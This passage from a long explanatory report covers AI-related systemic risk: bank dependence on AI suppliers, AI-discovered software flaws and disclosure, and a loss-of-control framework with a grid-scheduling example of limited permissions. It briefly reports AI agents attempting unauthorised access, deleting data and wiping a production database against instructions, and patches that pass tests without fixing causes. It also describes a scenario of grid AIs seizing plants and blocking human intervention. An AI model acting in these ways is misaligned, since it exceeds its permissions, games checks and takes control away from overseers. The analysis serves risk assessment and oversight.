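Nobody has yet checked whether companies that do well on these indicators have fewer or less serious accidents. Simons and colleagues suggest testing this against databases of AI incidents. But public reporting of incidents is itself one of the 16 indicators, so a company that reports everything would raise both its score and its number of recorded incidents. Unless the researchers can count the incidents that other companies don't report, the most open company could look like the most dangerous, much as the countries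 that tested most for COVID-19 did in the spring of 2020.

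## Banks and AI: monitoring shared dependencies in the financial system

Financial authorities assess the whole system as well as each bank, because sound banks can still fail together. A supervisor might find each of fifty banks sound without noticing that they all run on the same cloud provider. The banks might also all react to bad news in the same way. Selling its riskier bonds is sensible for a bank with mounting losses, but if every bank sells, prices collapse and everyone's losses grow.

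Shared dependencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Many banks looked well diversified because they had spread their money over thousands of mortgages, but they had bought into much the same mortgages as each other. The G20, a group of large economies, then created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to monitor risks that could spread across borders, as The Record notes. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, but it can't force any of them to act.

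### Four vulnerabilities

The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identified four main ways AI could make the financial system more fragile.

The first is reliance on a few suppliers. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models. Few banks could build all of these themselves, so they rent them from a small number of companies. A problem at one of those companies can disrupt many banks at once.

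The second is correlated market behaviour. Banks and funds that use similar models and data are likely to reach similar conclusions about what to buy, whom to lend to and what to charge. They may then sell together in a panic, and automation leaves less time to stop them.

AI increases cyber risk for banks. Criminals can use it to attack more often and do more damage, and banks that adopt it send more data to more outside companies, which gives attackers more ways in.

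The last vulnerability is weak models, data and governance. Banks often can't explain how a model reached its answer or inspect the data behind it, so a bank without good controls may rely on a faulty model for a long time. If forty banks use the same model and it underestimates a risk, the problem extends beyond the individual banks to the whole financial system.

The FSB also worried about fraud, disinformation and "misaligned" AI systems, which act outside the legal or ethical limits their users intended. A year later it admitted that specific indicators for misalignment were hard to identify.

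### What the authorities measure

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) followed up in October 2025 with *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The FSB had surveyed its members early that year and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

A large majority of the authorities collected data on how widely financial firms used AI, usually through questionnaires. Many of these were voluntary, so the firms that answered may not have been typical. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often. Definitions also varied. Some banks that buy a model and modify it report it as a third party's model, while others report it as their own, so two banks that are equally dependent on third parties can look quite different in the statistics.

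The FSB distinguished direct indicators from proxies. A direct indicator of AI adoption would be an inventory of everything banks use AI for, broken down by activity, type of AI and importance to the business. Proxies, such as patent applications, job advertisements and spending on technology, are cheap to collect and often up to date. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and whether they plan to in the next six months. But the survey covers the largest financial firms unevenly, and a bank that answers yes could be using AI to draft emails or to approve loans.

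Patent counts can mislead as a proxy for banks' dependence on AI suppliers. The biggest US banks filed over 1,400 AI-related applications in ten years, but the AI share of their patents levelled off in the last three. A bank has no reason to patent a chatbot it rents, so dependence on suppliers could be growing rapidly even though that share is flat.

### Correlation is the least monitored

Very few authorities collected data on market correlation, and some of those only asked firms to rank herding against other risks or formed impressions from conversations with traders.

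The Financial Stability Board had no direct indicator to offer, because nobody yet has a good measure of how AI models interact in a market, or stress tests that cover these interactions. It suggested three proxies: how many firms use each popular model or source of training data, whether asset prices move together more where AI is common, and how much autonomy AI has in trading and lending. All three are hard to interpret, because prices move together for many reasons, including real news, and firms don't like to disclose how they trade.

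There is still little evidence that AI has caused correlated market movements. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. The result suggests that enough investors used ChatGPT for its outages to be detectable in market data, but it doesn't establish that they were all making the same trades.

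Older technology provides an example of the danger. In the 1980s, many American funds used "portfolio insurance", a rule for selling share futures automatically as prices fell. The rule made sense for a single fund, but when US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, the official inquiry concluded that these automatic sales had made the crash worse. The funds were linked by a shared strategy rather than by a supplier that failed, and a shared strategy is harder for a supervisor to find in a list of contracts.

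### The supply chain behind a bank's chatbot

The authorities had made the most progress in tracking suppliers, so the FSB did a detailed case study of the supply chain for generative AI, which produces text and images. The study divided it into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure (mainly cloud services), training data, pre-trained models, and the applications that bank staff or customers see. The market for specialised chips was the most concentrated.

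A bank that uses an AI application may have a contract only with the company that sells it. That company rents a model from a second company, which runs it in a third company's data centre, on chips from a fourth. Supervisors call the more distant companies *nth-party* providers, and banks have little ability to check on them. The large technology companies have also been expanding into neighbouring layers of this supply chain, so a bank that buys from several brands may be paying the same company more than once.

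Surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority show that British financial firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers is growing quickly. Third parties implemented 17% of the AI uses that firms reported in 2022 and 33% in 2024. The three most common model suppliers made up 18% of those that firms named in 2022 and 44% in 2024. The top three cloud providers had about three-quarters of usage. The latest figures are two years old, and the FSB thinks adoption has accelerated since.

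Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are one way for banks to reduce their dependence on AI suppliers. A bank that runs such a model on its own machines doesn't lose it when the developer has an outage. In July 2025, six of the top 25 language models on a public leaderboard had open-source licences. But if every bank downloads the same model, this does nothing to reduce correlated behaviour among them and might even increase it.

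### Criticality, concentration and substitutability

The Financial Stability Board proposed judging a supplier by three tests, taken from its general guidance on third parties.

| Test | Question | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Would losing the service threaten the bank, its essential operations or its main legal duties? | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans |
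| Concentration | How much of the system relies on one supplier, or on several closely connected ones? | Number of critical services per supplier; market shares in each layer |
| Substitutability | Could banks replace the service quickly and at a bearable cost? | Time and cost of switching; number of competitors; their prices and performance |

A supplier matters to the whole financial system when many banks depend on it, its service is critical, and it is hard to replace, especially if those banks are large. A monopoly over software that summarises meetings would pose no great danger, because banks can operate without it. A critical service would also pose no great danger if banks could replace it in an hour.

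Few authorities tried to assess criticality, and those that did mostly relied on the banks' own ratings. British firms rated about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. This low share is only partly reassuring, because a bank rates what a failure would do to itself and cannot know how many of its competitors the same failure would affect. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying substitutability in depth.

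### A concentration index and the layer below

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to review mergers. To calculate it, they square each supplier's percentage share and add the results. If three companies supply banks with AI models and have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the index is

60² + 20² + 20² = 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400.

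The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, has a maximum of 10,000, for a single supplier. Three equal suppliers would score about 3,333. Under guidelines US authorities issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If each bank uses one supplier and market shares are measured by number of banks, a score of about 4,400 means that two banks picked at random have a 44% chance of using the same supplier.

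The index treats the three suppliers as separate, but they may not be. If each supplier runs its models on a single cloud provider, the concentration that matters in an outage depends on which suppliers share a provider.

| Cloud arrangement | Shares by cloud provider | HHI for the cloud layer |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplier has its own | 60, 20, 20 | 4,400 |
| The two small suppliers share one | 60, 40 | 5,200 |
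| The large supplier shares with a small one | 80, 20 | 6,800 |
| All three share one | 100 | 10,000 |

The index for models is 4,400 in every row. In the last row, any two banks are certain to depend on the same cloud provider, so a bank with a second model supplier as a backup would lose both if that provider failed. An assessor therefore needs an index for each layer and has to know which companies the suppliers themselves depend on.

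Published figures are rarely good enough for that. The British figure for models, 44% for the top three, is compatible with an HHI anywhere between about 650 and 1,940, depending on how the three divide their share and how small the others are. The market could therefore be open or highly concentrated. The cloud figure is more informative, because a top three with about 75% implies an HHI of at least 1,875 however they divide it.

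### The outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024. The company's security software runs deep inside Windows to spot attacks. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, which crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already installed it tended to crash again on restarting, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

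The financial system came through the outage fairly well. The London Stock Exchange's news service could not publish company announcements for part of the morning, though trading continued. Capitec, a large South African bank, reported nationwide disruption. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the biggest American companies $5.4 billion, including more than $1 billion for banks.

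The CrowdStrike outage is the best available test of whether the FSB's measures would identify a dangerous supplier, although it involved neither AI nor an attacker. The results are mixed. CrowdStrike had around 15% of the market for this type of software by revenue, which would add only 225 points to an HHI, and the affected machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers. The outage did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers included many large organisations that run essential services. An index weighted by what the customers do would have been a better warning than market share.

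Criticality would also have been easy to misjudge. Because security software isn't a banking service, a bank could have classed it as a support tool, even though it could stop the computers that ran everything else. Substitutability would not have helped banks recover, because having a rival's product ready would not have restarted the machines. Banks needed people who could repair computers quickly, and the FSB's guidance does mention how recoverable a service is, alongside the three tests.

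CrowdStrike had sent the faulty update to everyone at once. The most useful remedy was to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they received them, which the company began doing afterwards. A mistake then reaches only some customers before somebody notices, even if the supplier's market share stays the same. AI suppliers that change a model for all their customers overnight create a similar risk.

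### The sound practices and the warning of August 2026

In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which sets out twelve practices for firms that adopt AI. The first four concern how a firm governs AI in general, including the duties of its board. The other eight cover particular uses, including model choice, data checks, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

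The twelfth practice deals with concentration. In the draft, the FSB recommended that banks record their exposure to AI suppliers and ask those suppliers how they manage their own supply chains, for instance whether they have tested how they would cope with a severe shortage of chips or energy. For important and risky uses, a bank should have an exit strategy, which could be a second supplier or a return to manual work. The FSB also suggested joint exercises with AI companies.

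This advice is sensible for a single bank, but the FSB asked each bank to manage concentration at its own level, and fifty banks can all write an exit strategy that names the same second supplier. Going back to manual work also becomes less realistic every year that staff don't practise it. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the final version, published on 15 October, includes the loss of human skills among its risks. It also has more on AI agents than the draft did. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

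The practices are voluntary, and the FSB said that they were not an international standard. But the law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether banks are meeting their existing legal duties.

Between the draft and the final version, the FSB's tone became more urgent. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned about the most advanced AI models on 31 August in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). The Financial Stability Board (2026) summarised the most immediate concern as the models' effect on cyber risk. AI companies and a British government institute had recently reported that models had taken unauthorised action against outside systems during testing, and AI had become much better at finding software flaws.

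Bailey thought such models could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* explains that an attack on one widely used supplier could then hit many institutions and markets together. This connects two of the four vulnerabilities of 2024, because concentration gives attackers a better target and AI makes attacks cheaper.

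The letter asked firms to prepare for several of them, or a technology they share, to fail at the same time. Firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed. That would help whatever the cause of the failure, as would a tested backup procedure on paper. Bailey also called on governments to support the safe release of AI models, which is mostly outside a financial supervisor's control.

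Another of Bailey's concerns, which has received less attention, is that AI companies and the big cloud providers increasingly invest in each other, while share prices reflect great optimism about both. If one got into financial difficulty, the losses could spread to the others. A bank's supplier could then be in trouble just as the bank's investments in the same industry were losing value. Indicators based on contracts and market shares would not reveal that connection.

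### Should there be a limit?

So far, monitoring AI has not led to a general limit on how much banks may depend on one supplier. The FSB has recommended better data, exit strategies and exercises. Three days before the final practices came out, Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that safe adoption would remain an important part of the FSB's 2027 agenda.

Some jurisdictions directly supervise the suppliers they have designated as critical, according to the Financial Stability Board. The European Union is one. In November 2025 its supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend or stop using a designated supplier that doesn't deal with its risks. This power comes closest to a limit, but the law behind it dates from 2022, before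 most of the monitoring described here, and its use depends on a supplier's conduct, not its market share.

International standards normally limit a bank's exposure to a single borrower, or group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its core capital. There is no comparable numerical limit on a bank's reliance on a single supplier.

The argument for acting is that no bank has a good reason to diversify for the sake of the system. Each chooses the supplier that suits it best and doesn't bear the extra harm when forty others make the same choice. More data won't change that incentive. In 2024, banks still regarded most of their AI uses as replaceable or minor, but they will find it harder to switch once they have rebuilt their operations around one company's agents. Collingridge's dilemma suggests acting before then.

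There are also strong arguments against such a limit. The largest suppliers can often afford better security than small ones, so a limit could push banks towards companies that fail more often. It might also deny some banks the best tools for defending themselves. The Financial Stability Board warned that a bank with too many suppliers may struggle to manage the complexity. Capping the share of work each bank gives to one supplier also wouldn't necessarily protect the system. If every bank split its work equally between the same two suppliers, they would all meet a 50% cap, but a failure at either supplier could still disrupt every bank in the country. A cap on a supplier's share of the whole market would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which banks must leave a supplier that exceeded it.

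The measurements are also too uncertain to support a fixed threshold. A regulator who can't tell whether the HHI for models is 650 or 1,940 would struggle to defend a limit in court, and a limit on models would still leave banks dependent on one cloud if the permitted suppliers all used it.

A better rule for now would probably limit unprepared dependence. A bank could use a single AI supplier for a critical service if it had shown, in a realistic test, that it could keep the service running without that supplier for a set number of days. Supervisors would need to run some of these tests for many banks at once, because a backup supplier that can take on one extra bank may not be able to take on many. In the example with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, if the largest supplier failed and its customers moved equally to the other two, each would have to serve 50% of the market, two and a half times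 its normal load.

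## Software flaws found by AI in 2026: when finding outruns repair

A bank that learns it depends too heavily on one supplier becomes safer only if someone acts on the finding. For most of the assessments described so far, it is hard to trace whether anyone did, or whether it helped. Software flaws are easier to follow. AI models found thousands of them in 2026, and public records show what happened to many.

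A flaw here is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, for instance to steal data or take over the machine. Security specialists call such a mistake a "vulnerability", using the word in its narrow computing sense.

### From finding to repair

The usual procedure is *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. They check that it is real, decide how serious it is, and write, test and release a correction (a *patch*). The finder keeps quiet for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publishes the details even if no patch exists. Most published flaws get a number in the international catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).

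Every organisation that runs the program then has to install the patch, and many are slow to do so. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by the security company Tenable, summarises Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. It reports that the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and that software flaws were the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches.

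### Severity and the chance of an attack

An organisation with thousands of machines can't install every patch at once, so it has to rank them. Most organisations start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The basic score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with how much damage a successful attacker could do. A score of 9 or more counts as critical.

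The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a statistical model, trained on past attacks, that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CVSS does not estimate how likely an attack is, and the two systems can rank the same flaws in opposite orders, as in this invented example from a hospital.

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | A specialised laboratory program | Common website software |
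| What an attacker gains | Full control of the machine | Some contact details |
| CVSS severity | 9.8 | 6.5 |
| EPSS probability | 0.2% | 60% |

A ranks first under CVSS, but EPSS scores B as 300 times as likely to be attacked. To choose between them, the hospital also needs to know how much an attack would cost it. Suppose the hospital would be among the victims of any attack, and would lose £5 million from an attack through A or £10,000 from one through B. The expected losses are then 0.002 × £5 million = £10,000 for A and 0.6 × £10,000 = £6,000 for B, so the hospital should patch A first. If an attack through A would cost only £1 million, the expected loss for A falls to £2,000 and the hospital should patch B first.

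CVSS resembles a vulnerability assessment, while EPSS is a forecast. Forecasting is more practical for software flaws than for most new technologies because there are thousands of past attacks to learn from. But a model trained on past attacks may be wrong about attackers with much better tools.

### The surge in recorded flaws

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted 93,450 new CVE entries in 2026 by 9 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The French technology site Clubic reported that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year, according to the news site Krebs on Security.

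Most of the flaws counted in these figures were probably there already. The count rises when more people look, as reported COVID-19 cases did when countries tested more, so the figures don't show that software suddenly got worse.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year. That was 1.4% of the number of new entries, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Clubic's report in November also put the share near 1.4%.

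Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, the number exploited doubles when the total does. At 100,000 entries, 1.4% is 1,400 exploited flaws, whereas VulnCheck (2026) added 884 to its list in all of 2025. Based on the first-half figures, only about 35,000 new entries had also been published by the end of June, so nearly two thirds of the year's flaws became public after that, and attackers have had little time to work on them.

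So far, attackers have not exploited flaws found with AI's help at an unusual rate. They had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Perhaps AI finds the same mixture of serious and trivial flaws that people do, or perhaps it finds more dangerous ones and maintainers fix them in time. The data would look the same in either case.

### Anthropic's ledger

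The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and security researchers access to its models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic also uses the models to search open-source software for flaws, and publishes running totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
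| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity reviewed Anthropic's ledger of individual findings and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Poireault (2026) reported his count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an article for Infosecurity Magazine.

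Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that both sets of figures come from Anthropic. The 217 are entries with the status "fixed". The 629 also include flaws for which maintainers released a patch without answering the report. Of roughly 5,085 reports, maintainers had therefore fixed 4% by the first count and 12% by the second. VulnCheck also compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%, but that comparison is unfair because maintainers had never seen most of the candidates.

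Garrity also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in its glossary as a second record of one of Anthropic's own findings.

On 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share patched had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The actual time is probably shorter, since many reports are recent and some of the unreviewed ones will turn out to be mistaken.

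### Repair as the bottleneck

First, there are too few people to check the flaws that models find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The company responded with a scanner that sends findings directly to maintainers who sign up. This gets reports out faster but leaves the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

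Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault reports that of the 34 Stenberg had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. The severity ratings don't help maintainers much in deciding what to read first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude, Anthropic's model, rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because handling them privately took too much time.

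AI could also write the patches. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else. Few patches met this standard. The models often fixed part of the problem or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models have since replaced both, and six hard cases are weak evidence about routine ones, but maintainers still have to review any patch they can't trust.

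Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a public program, so the number isn't directly comparable with 629. Still, a rich company that controls its own code and pays its own engineers can evidently fix problems faster than scattered volunteers can.

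### Attackers and defenders

Finding flaws faster helps both attackers and defenders, and whether it leaves people safer depends on who acts on the flaws first. In August, the Financial Stability Board warned that AI could make attacks cheaper and faster. In November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined both sides in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026).

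The GAO describes attackers using AI to make more convincing fake messages and images, to work faster and at larger scale, and to run agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. Some agents have also entered outside systems during tests, with no criminal involved. Defenders use AI to find flaws in source code and to sift large amounts of network data, but they face obstacles that attackers mostly don't, including the cost of fitting new tools into old systems, privacy problems, a shortage of skilled staff and fragmented rules. There are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so any claim that one side is winning is based on weak measurements.

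Some attackers have little need for new flaws, as one of the GAO's examples shows. In February 2026, a person with few skills used commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The affected devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, so patching every flaw in Anthropic's ledger would not have stopped the attack.

The GAO offers a menu of 16 policy options. Several are routine, such as applying basic security practices better and maintaining staff's existing skills. Another is to have simple rule-based tools or manual procedures as a fallback for critical security work when an AI system fails.

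### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had noticed several worrying flaws in it in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, discovered that attackers could use flaws of this kind to take over web servers. OpenAI and another firm, Wiz, found the same thing independently within weeks. The flaws became known as PHP2Shell and scored 9.2 for severity.

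The finders and PHP's maintainers planned to supply the largest hosting companies first and release the patch to everyone on Thursday 22 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) describes how leaks disrupted this plan. On Tuesday, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate on internet forums, and people started searching for the flaws themselves. The maintainers moved the release forward to Wednesday. Calif accidentally published a video of the attack working, and copies spread before it could delete the original. Chainguard, a software distributor, then published the patch more than six hours early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it.

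Many organisations took their own services down while they patched, and for about a day these shutdowns did more visible damage than the attackers. More than 30 British government services went offline, as did Dutch, German, Belgian and French government websites. Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempts to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before the patch. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). On 26 October, SC Media UK described successful attacks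 on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and attacks in four countries, which it linked to Chinese hackers. A week later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that a new exploit was causing severe damage to servers. More flaws emerged, including a related one on 23 November that *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described as reopening the same route.

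By December the security press, including Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether everyone had overreacted. The quiet first week can't settle the question, because the flaws were hard to exploit and the big hosting companies patched quickly, and either would have kept the week quiet. Whittaker, who had expected mass break-ins, credits both the coordination and luck.

### When to publish a weakness

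SÅRK, the Swedish committee, had to decide in 1979 how much to publish about the country's weak points. People who find software flaws make the same decision every day, under time pressure.

The case for secrecy is that publishing a flaw before people can protect themselves arms attackers. Cloudflare's figures show how quickly attackers respond. Even a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Secrecy also worked for most of the PHP case, keeping the flaws out of public view for ten weeks, although the attempts of 17 October suggest that at least one attacker had stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

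The first argument for openness is what happened to PHP between 2024 and 2026. No outsiders were pressing for a repair, so the flaws stayed in place until AI-assisted researchers made them dangerous. When flaws are kept secret, users don't know to take a service offline, and outsiders can't check a company's claims. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and effectively asking people to trust it.

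AI strengthens the case for openness in another way, because keeping a flaw secret helps less if someone else is about to discover it. Suppose another team has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw in any 30 days. The chance that no other team has found it after 90 days is 0.9³, or 73%. If better tools raise the 30-day chance of discovery to 40%, that figure drops to 0.6³, or 22%. Three independent discoveries of the PHP flaws within weeks suggest that such a rise is at least plausible.

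This is why Anthropic shortened its deadlines. From January 2027, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), it will give maintainers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, instead of 90. Once a patch is out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details.

The reasoning about rediscovery is sound, but a shorter deadline doesn't add maintainers. If they can't keep up, more flaws will become public without a patch. The second change also has a drawback. Given Verizon's median of 43 days, many organisations would probably still be exposed when the details came out. Anthropic promises to send a patch or workaround where it can and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It could also pay for the maintainers' time. The PHP Foundation told reporters that bug reports were rising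 while its number of contributors stayed about the same.

The ledger shows that openness and secrecy can sometimes coexist. Before revealing a flaw, Anthropic publishes a *hash* of its report, a string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report, but changing a single letter would produce a different hash. When Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company hasn't altered the text since publishing the original hash. A hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious, so it answers only part of Schneier's complaint.

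Equipment that runs critical infrastructure may be hard to update, so Anthropic makes an exception to its deadline and agrees on a timetable with the supplier. If a repair takes a year, the operator has to assume that somebody else will find the flaw before it is fixed. While waiting for the patch, the operator can disconnect the equipment from the internet or practise running the service without it.

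## AI in essential services and the conditions for losing control of it

An operator can disconnect a faulty system only if the service can run without it. Disconnection gets harder as electricity, water and telephone companies build AI into their daily work. Two recent assessments cover the resulting risks to society. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concerns the conditions in which people could lose control of an AI system. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines AI in American critical infrastructure.

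### Three degrees of losing control

Official definitions of "loss of control" differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct a model, which could include a model that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition applies only when there is "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues tried to resolve this difference using two measures, *severity*, which is how many people an event harms and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard the harm is to stop.

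Loss of control can be divided into three degrees. A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to contain. In 2025, for example, a coding agent wiped a company's production database after being told not to change anything. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold taken from a 2011 US national risk assessment and adjusted for inflation.

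Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see what researchers mean by losing control of AI. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. None was priced below $1.4 billion, which is not very surprising, since the works were mostly about the dangers of much more advanced AI.

A more serious problem with the pricing is that Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and for persistence, so their chart can't show an event that is expensive but quick to stop. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was roughly such an event. The company withdrew its update quickly, but the damage to large American companies alone was nearly four times the threshold. Stix and colleagues list events like this as a subject for future research.

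The cost estimates for individual scenarios are also very rough. In one scenario, an AI security system locks human administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks. Its estimated cost of $13.3 trillion is the midpoint between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, which come from imagining that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had struck the entire United States.

### Limiting what a system can reach

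Researchers don't agree on which abilities make an AI system dangerous, how much of each is too much, or how they combine, which makes it hard to prevent loss of control by watching for those abilities. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on what people give the system, which an operator can check today. Sarewitz and colleagues took the same approach when they set aside predictions of the hazard.

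A system's *deployment context* is where it works and what it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is in a different context from one that selects targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would do severe harm and could spread too fast for people to respond. The playbook's examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research.

*Affordances* are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as an email account or a connection to a machine. *Permissions* are what the system is authorised to do with them. An AI might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it.

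Suppose a grid operator wants an AI to schedule its power stations. Because the stakes are high, the operator reviews everything the AI might use and grants only what the task requires.

| Affordance | Needed for the task? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and demand forecasts | Yes | Read only |
| Power station controls | Yes | Change total output by at most 100 megawatts every five minutes |
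| Switches that cut off whole districts | No | None; the AI has no connection to them |
| Email and the open internet | No | None; forecasts arrive over a one-way link |
| The AI's own software and limits | No | None; only engineers can change them |

If the grid has 800 megawatts in reserve and the AI wrongly reduces output as fast as it can, the reserve will last 40 minutes. The human controllers have that long to notice and take over. If the limit were 400 megawatts, they would have ten minutes.

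The playbook also calls for operators to consider every action an affordance makes possible, including its effects on connected systems. In this example, the AI can't switch off a district directly but could cause a blackout by reducing output for long enough. Denying it access to the switches is worthwhile, but the limit on speed probably matters more.

One of the 12 priced scenarios, by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux, shows what could happen without such limits. American utilities hand over much of the grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. The systems use increasingly long and frequent blackouts to balance supply and demand. People buy batteries, which increases demand, so the systems take control of power plants and hold back battery production. Eventually some of the systems block human intervention entirely. To estimate the damage, Stix and colleagues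 assumed that 5–15% of demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, at a cost of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The two regions use roughly 6,500 million megawatt-hours a year, so the damage would be between $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion.

### The state of vulnerability

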